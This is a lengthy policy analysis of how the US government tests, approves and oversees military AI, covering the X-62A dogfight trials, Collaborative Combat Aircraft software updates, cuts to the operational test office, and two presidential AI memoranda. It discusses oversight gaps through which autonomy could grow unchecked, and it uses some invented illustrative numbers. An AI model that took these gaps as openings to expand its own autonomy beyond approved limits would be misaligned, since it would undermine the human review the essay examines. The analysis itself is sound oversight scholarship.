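Kohler (2024), writing for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead places all 21 flights before the dogfights began. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much the AI's behaviour changed.

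In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team first had the AI defend itself, then let it attack, and finally flew the two jets nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a team member as saying that the AI broke none of the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for pilots. This is good evidence that the tests were safe, but Kohler gives no count of automatic trips, so the unused switch does not prove that the AI stayed inside all 200 limits by itself.

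On early test flights, pilots found that Shield AI's software closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the software's training. According to the company, precision and safety improved in the next tests.

Valpiani told Defense One that, to be trusted, the AI had to achieve the objectives of a fight while following pilots' norms. Officials withheld the record of wins and losses for "national security reasons", so the public has evidence only about the norms. A co-founder of Shield AI told The War Zone that its fighter AI wins 99.9% of engagements, but the company sells the product, so its claim can't replace the official record.

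### Clearing a software change within hours

The War Zone reports that engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily during three test periods. They loaded some changes while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of the same AI in flight.

The team could not certify each version because, according to Valpiani, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. Instead, it relied on the safety trips to protect the aircraft whichever version was flying. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips let engineers fly an AI, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. Neither Kohler nor the laboratory describes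 a separate sign-off for each version.

In effect, a new version of the AI was not a material change as long as the limits around it stayed the same. This suits research, where engineers learn by changing things often, but it would not work as a capability cap. The safety trips keep the aircraft within safe flying conditions, so the AI could become far better at winning fights overnight without triggering a new decision. The method also depends on someone on board to take over. An uncrewed aircraft could monitor the same 200 limits, but it would need another way to recover after disconnecting the AI.

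Engineers have since tried enforcing limits more gently. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, so that the aircraft stays safe without a sudden handover. In September 2024 a human pilot flew the X-62A and deliberately pushed against the limits, and the software passed all 14 test points. In April 2026 the Air Force tested further rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

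Such software could keep a drone above a minimum altitude or inside a boundary on a map, and an inspector could check the limit by trying to make the drone cross it. The software would not limit the AI's skill within those bounds.

### What DARPA controls

DARPA gives its programme managers limited terms and wide freedom to take risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018). Managers exercise control mainly through funding. Dividing a programme into phases lets them decide at each stage whether to keep funding a team, although outsiders may not learn the reasons. Boeing and the Georgia Tech Research Institute won ACE contracts in 2020, but DARPA did not list them among the developers whose AI flew in December 2022 and did not explain why in its announcement.

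Other organisations did much of the testing, with varying degrees of independence. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, built the simulator and the computer-controlled opponents for the 2020 trials. It later flew its own AI on the X-62A alongside the other developers, and it could not independently test software it had written.

The Test Pilot School was more independent of the developers. Its pilots could disconnect the AI, and the Air Force, which assesses the risk of test flights, could refuse to fly. But the school was also DARPA's partner, and the two were joint finalists for a major aviation prize for their work. Valpiani later became a DARPA programme manager and ran ACE's successor until July 2026. Experience on both sides is useful, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone overlooked a danger, but the testers and the sponsor both gained from the programme's success.

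DARPA has no regulatory power over the weapons its research makes possible. Its charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013), gives it the primary task of maintaining American technological superiority. The director may allocate funds, sign contracts, supervise projects, set procedures for work done for DARPA and obtain the reports these duties require. No clause lets the agency license a weapon, cap its performance or inspect it once a service has fielded it. DARPA can therefore set testing rules for an ACE contractor but has no general right to examine a squadron's aircraft.

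The 2013 charter is no longer in force, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes much the same role for the agency, that of catalysing the development of military technology. The charter also required DARPA to speed the transfer of successful projects to the armed services. Its direct control over a technology therefore tends to end before troops use it, which is when a cap on fielded weapons would begin to matter.

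### AIR, ASIMOV and SABER

The 2023 dogfights covered a small part of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists things the X-62A could not yet test, including real sensors, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force partly addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026, when AI used live infrared data to steer the jet towards another aircraft and intercept it.

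DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), extends the work to groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range, where the AI must act on incomplete and uncertain information. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit developed under ACE. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA has several such aircraft, whereas ACE depended on a single jet.

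The announcement describes a working testbed and gives no combat results. Tests with several AI pilots were still to come, and Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it. The staging resembles ACE's, with a human in the cockpit first and teams of uncrewed aircraft later.

Two other DARPA programmes aim to produce better measurements. One, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), is developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. An approval gate could use these benchmarks. For example, officials might let a drone attack a lone warship at sea but keep it out of a crowded port until it did well on harder cases.

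SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The human pilot in ACE's dogfights tried to outfly the AI, whereas a SABER team might try to deceive its sensors or corrupt its data. Either programme could give approvers better evidence, but DARPA would still have no authority to keep a weapon that scored poorly out of service.

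### The sponsor as monitor

DARPA and its partners could compare the same AI in simulation and in flight, see which version was running and ask the pilots what had gone wrong, which let them find and correct faults between flights. An outside inspector would rarely get this access. A foreign government checking compliance with a treaty would be unlikely to receive the code, and even less likely to be allowed aboard the aircraft.

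Although a sponsor may go easy on its own programme, DARPA's interests mostly favoured strictness on flight safety, because a crash could have killed the crew and discredited the whole effort. DARPA had no similar incentive to limit the AI's capability. ACE's stated goal was "human-level" autonomy, and by 2026 DARPA was speaking of "dominant AI". If the AI fought much better than planned, DARPA would count that as a success, whereas a cap would be meant to prevent it. ACE therefore supports the claim that staged testing can protect test crews, but it offers no evidence that staging can limit capability, because that was never its aim.

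Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024. His flight was a public show of confidence at a time when the Air Force planned to buy more than a thousand autonomous drones to fly beside its crewed fighters. But the results of the dogfights were classified, so the public could not judge how well the AI fought or whether its performance had justified each new stage.

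## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: autonomy bought in increments

The autonomous drones that Kendall wanted to fly beside crewed fighters, now called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are going into production. The Air Force plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and about 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. It buys the aircraft in batches called increments and the software that flies their missions under separate contracts. Because crews can replace that software without rebuilding the aircraft, a drone that officials approved last year could do much more this year without looking any different.

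### Aircraft and software under separate contracts

Each CCA carries two layers of software. Flight autonomy handles the basics of flying and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy takes broad instructions from a pilot in a crewed fighter and decides how to carry them out. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The government owns the standard that connects the two layers, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. All suppliers must follow it, so mission software from any of them should run on any CCA.

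Six companies hold six-year software contracts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to be the main supplier for Increment 1. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that after six months the Air Force will assess how close each of the three has come to the criteria for initial operational capability, the point at which the first units can use the aircraft. It will then keep one or two companies for another six months and choose a winner by summer 2027. It may still order software from any of the six, and a large fly-off after three years could displace the winner.

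The U.S. Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives pilots the combat capability they need. A supplier therefore earns more by adding abilities that pilots value, and the announcement sets no upper limit on those abilities.

The increments refer to groups of aircraft, not levels of autonomy. Increment 1 is the first batch, and Increment 2 will probably be a different design. The mission software follows its own schedule, so the autonomy of an Increment 1 aircraft could rise several times before the first Increment 2 aircraft flies.

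### From first flights to live missiles

General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with mission software from Collins. On 24 February a YFQ-44A completed a set of test points using Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched in flight to Anduril's Lattice software and repeated them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force was not considering Lattice for Increment 1 at the time. By June, Anduril was one of the three finalists.

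On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded production contracts to both aircraft makers. The contracts cover the first three lots and should deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. DefenseScoop reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the choice was based on schedule, cost and performance, and that the production aircraft would have roughly the same design as the prototypes. The Air Force approved the aircraft for production about a year before it expects to choose the main software that will fly their missions.

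Testing continued after the decision, and Anduril's drone fired a live missile at a digital target in July. The General Atomics drone did the same in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, reports that a human operator authorised the July shot and that the Air Force reserves the release of weapons to people. By that description, the aircraft is probably a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and it would not need the Pentagon's senior review unless it also had an autonomous attack mode.

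In October, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned the orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. On 26 October, several CCA flew in formation under Shield AI's Hivemind software and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

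As of early December 2026, both designs were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise later that month. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss the test plans or desired outcomes beforehand but would release "limited details" afterwards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a poor result would stop any part of the program. The first production order also depends on the 2027 budget, in which the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying the aircraft.

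Increment 2 is at a much earlier stage. Nine companies began early design work in December 2025. In late July 2026 Helfrich expected this work to last about ten more months, after which roughly six companies would move on to prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force could tap up to 6 vendors for second increment* (2026). Officials had not said whether they wanted cheap aircraft or more sophisticated ones, but they expected to need more from the engine than in Increment 1 and had hired six suppliers to work on engines in two sizes.

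### Why replaceable software strains a gate

Separating the layers lets engineers change the mission software often without endangering basic airworthiness, because the flight software beneath it stays the same. The X-62A's safety trips gave DARPA's engineers a similar freedom. But an official who certifies that a CCA is airworthy learns little about its operating level, which depends mostly on the mission software.

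The October flights show how quickly that level can change. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that Shield AI claimed two firsts in three weeks, with Hivemind carrying out orders from an airborne F-22 pilot and coordinating several aircraft in a simulated fight. Neither step needed a new airframe. These are the company's claims about demonstrations, and they don't establish how reliably the software performs.

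Helfrich regards this as the purpose of the design. "What you get on day one, that's just the first step," he said in a panel discussion that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. At that pace, by the time a board finished a 30-day review of one version, the aircraft would be about 30 versions ahead. The board could delay every update, approve a range of future changes in advance, or review only the changes somebody else had flagged as important. The last two options would leave much of the decision to the engineers.

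The same design could also help an inspector. On 24 February, two AI pilots flew the same test points in the same aircraft, so differences in their results would have come largely from the software. The Air Force uses this method to find the best supplier, but a government that wanted to cap the performance of mission software could use it to score each version before release.

### One update, tested step by step

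On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in California. Nobody was hurt. The Air Force and General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The autopilot is part of the flight software, which is supposed to stay stable while the mission software changes.

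Flights resumed in May after "technical authorities endorsed the software changes", according to a company news release quoted by Defense One (2026). The company did not name the authorities or their tests in the statement. The steps below therefore use invented numbers to illustrate how engineers could check such a fix.

1. They load the crashed aircraft's weight and balance into a simulator and run the old software. If the simulated aircraft flies normally, they have not yet found the cause.
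2. They run the corrected software on the same case and on similar ones, with more fuel, less fuel, and a missile in the weapons bay or none.
3. They repeat the 400 tests that the old version passed, including landings, hard turns and lost radio links. This is the regression test. The new version passes 398. It fails two hard turns just after a missile launch, when the aircraft suddenly becomes lighter and the new calculation adjusts too slowly.
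4. They correct that fault and run all 400 tests again, because the second repair may have disturbed something else. They also add the April crash to the set, so that every later version has to survive it.
5. They run the software on the real flight computer on the ground, then in the air, with gentle manoeuvres first.

Most of this work has to happen in simulation, because test flights are too few to find rare faults. Trimble reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the company's president, David Alexander, said its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but the new one, built for sharp fighter manoeuvres, had flown only about 43. If a fault occurs at random on one flight in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 flights is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35 per cent. Software updated overnight starts with no flights, although engineers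 can carry over some confidence from the parts they did not change.

Helfrich said the response to the prototype's crash vindicated a policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. General Atomics won its production contract 27 days after announcing the return to flight, and Helfrich said the crash had played no part in the decision.

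A change to the mission software could pass the same tests and still raise the operating level. Suppose the pilot used to tell each drone which enemy aircraft to pursue, and an update lets the drones divide the targets among themselves. All 400 tests would still pass, because the aircraft still take off, turn and hold their fire until the pilot gives permission. Regression tests check for lost abilities, so they would miss the one this update added. To notice it, testers would need another measurement, such as the number of decisions the pilot makes in each fight. If that number fell from twelve to three, the drones would have become more autonomous.

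### What reopens a review under the rules of 2026

The Pentagon introduced two sets of rules in September 2026 that affect updates, and neither would reliably catch a rise in a CCA's autonomy.

Hegseth's memo of 28 September bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. It covers only counter-drone systems, so it does not apply to the CCA, but its wording could become a model for other weapons. An update might, for example, let a counter-drone gun recognise targets at twice the distance with half as many false alarms. Officials could reasonably conclude that this large change lowers the risk, in which case the service could not repeat the review. That is sensible for a safety rule, since nobody gains from re-examining a weapon that has become safer, but it would fail as a capability cap because it lets through the improvements a cap is supposed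 to stop.

ExecutiveGov reports that the memo's provisional permissions let units use a weapon while officials finish the longer-term documentation, and that approvers may attach conditions or a time limit. Lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A time limit could make the approval gate stricter if each permission expired with the software version it covered, but would make it looser if officials renewed permissions routinely and never finished the full review.

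The corrected copy of the memo, dated 5 November, mainly changes who handles the legal work. According to Vincent, it removes references to a deputy general counsel for certain programmes and sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. She reports no change to the rule on material changes. Under the corrected memo, officials must also record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction".

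The other document, an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September and applies to software across the department. Teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The requirement clearly covers an AI model that helps a programmer write code. It less clearly covers the AI that flies the finished aircraft, although the stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable.

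An auditor could use such a record to find out which models contributed to a given version of the software, but making an entry in it does not stop an update. The instruction does contain a gate elsewhere, which requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. If a programmer made the same change by hand, this rule would not apply, though the code would still go through ordinary review and security testing.

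AI can also write regression tests. According to MeriTalk, the instruction extends the review of AI-generated code to automated tests. This is useful because a model that misunderstood a requirement could write both faulty code and a test that the code passes. The department's components must also confirm that an AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and keep monitoring it in use. As Harper describes these duties, they concern whether performance is sufficient. The checks could reveal that an aircraft had become much more capable, but nobody would be required to act on that finding.

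### The operational test office and its cuts

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers and buyers would report on whether it worked. Developmental tests check a weapon against its specification, while operational tests have ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions against an opponent who fights back.

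Under the law in 2025, the president appointed the director of operational test and evaluation with the Senate's consent. The director approved the operational test plans of major programmes, judged whether the tests were adequate and the weapon effective, and reported to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major programme could not move beyond low-rate production until that report was complete. The department could still go ahead after an unfavourable report, but Congress would know what the testers had found before it paid for more.

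In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The two-thirds budget cut proposed for 2027 would go further.

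Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The department's case has some merit, because each service has its own operational test agency and some work probably did overlap. But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, so cutting the overlapping work also removes the check on them. The saving is small compared with what the office oversees. It would buy about ten CCA at the Air Force's target price, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts at roughly $30 million each.

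Frequent updates make the loss of staff more serious. The office could examine a conventional fighter in one large test before full production, then turn to other work for years. To give the same assurance about a CCA, it would have to test the aircraft again whenever the mission software changed substantially, with about half its former staff.

### A command that could test its own weapons

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could move some of this testing closer to the people who want the weapons. On 30 September 2026 he set up Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. West and his deputy report directly to Hegseth. According to Vincent, their memo of 30 November describes the command's mission as working with industry to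 "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed weapons.

Accounts differ on how much the project needs from Congress. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. West's memo says that if Congress passes no new legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

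The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar body in its draft defence bill. Section 917 would authorise a U.S. Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, specialist careers and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review. The House had no matching provision, so the final bill may omit it.

Even without section 917, testing and fielding are moving closer together. The National Law Review expects a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Pentagon office that coordinates spending on uncrewed systems would handle technology development and the earlier, developmental tests. That office is also meant to try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

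The argument for letting a command run its own operational tests is reasonable. Its troops would depend on the weapons, so they would have a strong motive to reject unreliable ones, and they could test an update within days instead of waiting for an outside team. The services already test their own weapons this way. But the new command's leaders would have to show they had fielded many weapons quickly, and a failed test would count against them.

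A capability cap would sharpen the conflict. Troops have reason to report a weapon that performs badly, because they suffer for it, but little reason to report a drone that fights better than a rule allows, because it protects them. The operational test office does not enforce ceilings, but it could measure a drone's actual performance and report the result to Congress without the command's permission. Much would therefore depend on whether the office's director kept the power to approve the command's test plans and publish a separate judgement, and whether 46 people could use that power for weapons whose software might change overnight.

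## Two presidential memoranda: from banned uses to approval of vendor changes

American presidents also issue AI rules that bind both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and made agencies justify others. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced both documents with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It drops most of the bans but is stricter with suppliers, requiring that no company be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval.

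### The nine prohibited uses

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented NSM-25 as the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detailed limits. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* lists the three categories of use the framework regulated: prohibited, high-impact, and those affecting federal personnel.

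Six of the nine prohibitions protected individual rights. Agencies could not, for example, track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. The other three concerned intelligence and war:

- Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader.
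- They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff took responsibility for the estimates.
- They could not use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Stars and Stripes summarised the nuclear rule as a ban on systems that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. The rule's text also covered earlier steps, because "informing" a decision could include judging whether an enemy attack is under way. But it allowed AI in those steps as long as a person remained in the process, so a warning system could use AI of any quality to spot missile launches.

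All nine restricted use. The White House barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the listed things, so an agency could own software that could infer emotions from faces as long as it did not use the software for that purpose.

The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. It would not have governed the targeting software in the Wren, the invented drone, but would have covered a separate program that estimated how many civilians were near the Wren's target.

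### How agencies had to justify high-impact uses

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, such as those to safety, civil liberties or national security. The White House presumed that several activities were high-impact, including labelling someone a terrorist, using biometrics alone to identify people in real time for military action, and deploying malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight.

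Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying minimum practices to these uses. An agency first had to document the system's purpose, its expected benefits and the ways it might fail, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It could proceed only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It then had to test the system in a realistic setting, and could use it only if the tests confirmed that it worked as intended and that the risks were under control. Once the system was in service, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, train its operators, guard against over-reliance and hold periodic human reviews.

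This approval gate had a consequence for failure, but its threshold was a judgement about benefits and risks. "To the extent practicable", someone not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it. Like the signatories of the Pentagon's senior review, that person could belong to the agency that wanted the system, and could be its chief AI officer. The framework also did not require a new decision when a system was upgraded. Reviewers had to look for changes in context, risks and benefits at "appropriate intervals", so a much more capable version could arrive between reviews.

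The chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which created a conflict of interest. But waivers could not lift the nine prohibitions, so no chief AI officer could have excused an agency from testing a program that estimated casualties.

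Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waiver. The public would get only any categories of use that departments had added to the lists, the yearly number of waivers, and as much of the oversight officials' reports as secrecy allowed.

### Capability tests without a ceiling

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did order officials to measure capability. In it, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to seek to test at least two of the most advanced AI models before their public release. The institute would assess each model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other models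 with these abilities.

Developers took part in the tests voluntarily. If a model proved dangerous, the institute could send its findings and recommendations to the developer, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop a release and set no score that a model had to stay below.

The Energy Department's tests came closer to what an inspector of a capability cap would need. The White House told the department to test a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge, first with the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that could improve its performance. The second test measures latent capability. It could show, for example, that a model that fails at a task today would succeed after a week of further training. But the result would lead only to a recommendation on whether to take corrective action.

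NSM-25 and its framework therefore contained no capability cap. The memorandum also excluded the AI Safety Institute from evaluating systems that agencies were considering for their own national security work, and left that task to the agencies.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump's policy, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four parts, which he calls pillars:

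- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where those products do not suit the mission or its security needs.
- Assurance: they must ensure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test them.
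- Accountability: they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The four qualities under assurance are minimum standards, not caps. Controllability, for example, means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action.

The remaining use restrictions are in the accountability pillar, which has no equivalent of the 2024 rules on asylum decisions, casualty estimates or nuclear weapons. The nuclear rule may survive in other policies, or in the classified annex that Trump ordered. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted in June would put a similar rule into law.

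Agency heads must review their AI guidance every year, as NSM-25 also required. The White House also gave the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. These must include ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements and to maintain those systems in service. Such methods could help officials check whether a system in use is still the version they approved.

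### Approval over the vendor's changes

The biggest change is in who needs permission. The 2024 framework required agencies to justify their use of AI. NSPM-11 requires them to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without federal knowledge and approval. A vendor therefore needs the government's approval for any upgrade that materially changes such a system.

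The White House does not specify who approves a vendor's changes, what evidence the vendor must supply or which changes count as material. The White House's *Fact Sheet*, which summarises the memorandum, leaves out the word "materially" and refers to any modification "without prior approval". If officials followed that wording, a company would need permission for even the smallest correction, including an urgent fix for a security flaw.

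Suppose a company supplies a program that finds vehicles in satellite photographs. It prepares an update that raises the share of vehicles identified correctly from 80% to 92%, but also makes the program refuse to help select people as targets. Officials would probably welcome the first change and object to the second. They could reject the update and ask for a version with only the improvement in accuracy. They would then be using the approval gate to allow an increase in capability and block a restriction on use, which is the opposite of what a capability cap is for.

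The approval gate also applies only to changes made by outsiders. Agencies may customise commercial models themselves, and NSPM-11 does not require separate approval when they do. An agency that retrained the same program to track people would still have to meet the general duties of testing and lawful use, but it would need the vendor's consent only if the contract required it.

How well the approval gate works depends on where the software runs. A company's engineers can alter a model at any time if it runs on the company's own computers. If the government keeps a copy on a closed network, the engineers cannot reach it, and officials can compare it with the approved version. Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", but a clause can only forbid a company to interfere. The memorandum requires that the company be unable to interfere, which also takes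 a technical arrangement.

### Ending contracts, and the one-year exceptions

To enforce the policy, the White House orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. Agencies can end a contract for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also applies to subcontractors.

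It is unclear what conduct this covers, because the pillars mostly place duties on agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring read the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Most observers had Anthropic in mind, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over such limits. The text supports the firm's reading most clearly where a company can enforce its limits technically, for instance by cutting off access. A company that states its conditions openly before signing and cannot switch anything off would have a better argument that it is not preventing use. The firm expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements, which could settle what conduct is covered.

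Agency heads can grant waivers where they need a company's services for national security, for example to test a product or share intelligence about threats. Both presidents allowed one-year waivers, but for different purposes.

| | Waiver under the 2024 framework | Exception under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Using an AI system without one or more of the minimum safety practices | Keeping a contract that the agency would otherwise end |
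| Who grants it | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The agency, through a process its head may set up |
| Maximum length | One year, renewable | One year, with no rule on renewal |
| Who must be told | The department head and national security adviser, within three days | The president's science and national security advisers, within 30 days |
| Public record | The yearly number of waivers | None required |

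### The case for the change and the case against it

The administration's best argument is that troops who plan an operation around an AI system could die if its supplier switched it off halfway through over a commercial dispute or a moral objection. The White House says the requirement is meant to ensure that troops can rely on AI "when it matters most". But a company may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in its product. Under NSPM-11 it could still warn the government, but it could not withdraw the system on its own authority, so officials would need enough expertise to act on the warning quickly.

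Trump also argues that earlier rules slowed adoption while rivals advanced, and that they encouraged dependence on single vendors. The paperwork in the 2024 framework would certainly have taken time. The claim about vendors has less support in the text of NSM-25, which called for simpler purchasing rules so that less experienced companies could compete and the government would have "a wide range of AI systems". Agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier, contrary to the memorandum's instructions.

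Third, he argues that responsibility for military AI belongs to the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to the troops. A commander who answers for the results has a reason to be careful. But a commander usually answers after something has gone wrong, whereas the 2024 framework required an assessment before the agency used the system.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that nothing in the memorandum replaces that assessment. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts the concrete steps of the 2024 framework with NSPM-11's general promise to respect rights. EPIC also objects to a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot remove constitutional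 rights, but the wording could lead agencies to write narrower guidance.

EPIC is right that the memorandum contains no list of safety practices. But Trump ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days and to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian systems. That policy could restore some of the lost duties.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a sensible response to the government's dependence on technology it does not own. Contracts and partnerships give the government some influence over the companies, and buying from several of them keeps any one from becoming a choke point. He welcomes the decision to bring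 testing in-house, but the change may be smaller than he suggests, because NSM-25 had already left agencies to do their own evaluations of the systems they wanted. Agencies did lose the explicit duty to have someone outside the development team do an evaluation.

Nguyen also points out that the memorandum does not settle who sets the limits on military AI. It could be the company, the executive through its own reading of the law, the courts or Congress. NSPM-11 weakens the company's position without strengthening that of the courts or Congress. Citizens could not sue to enforce the 2024 framework either, because both documents state that they create no legally enforceable rights. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits and write the memorandum's main safeguards into law. This would answer the reasonable objection that unelected companies should not make these decisions.

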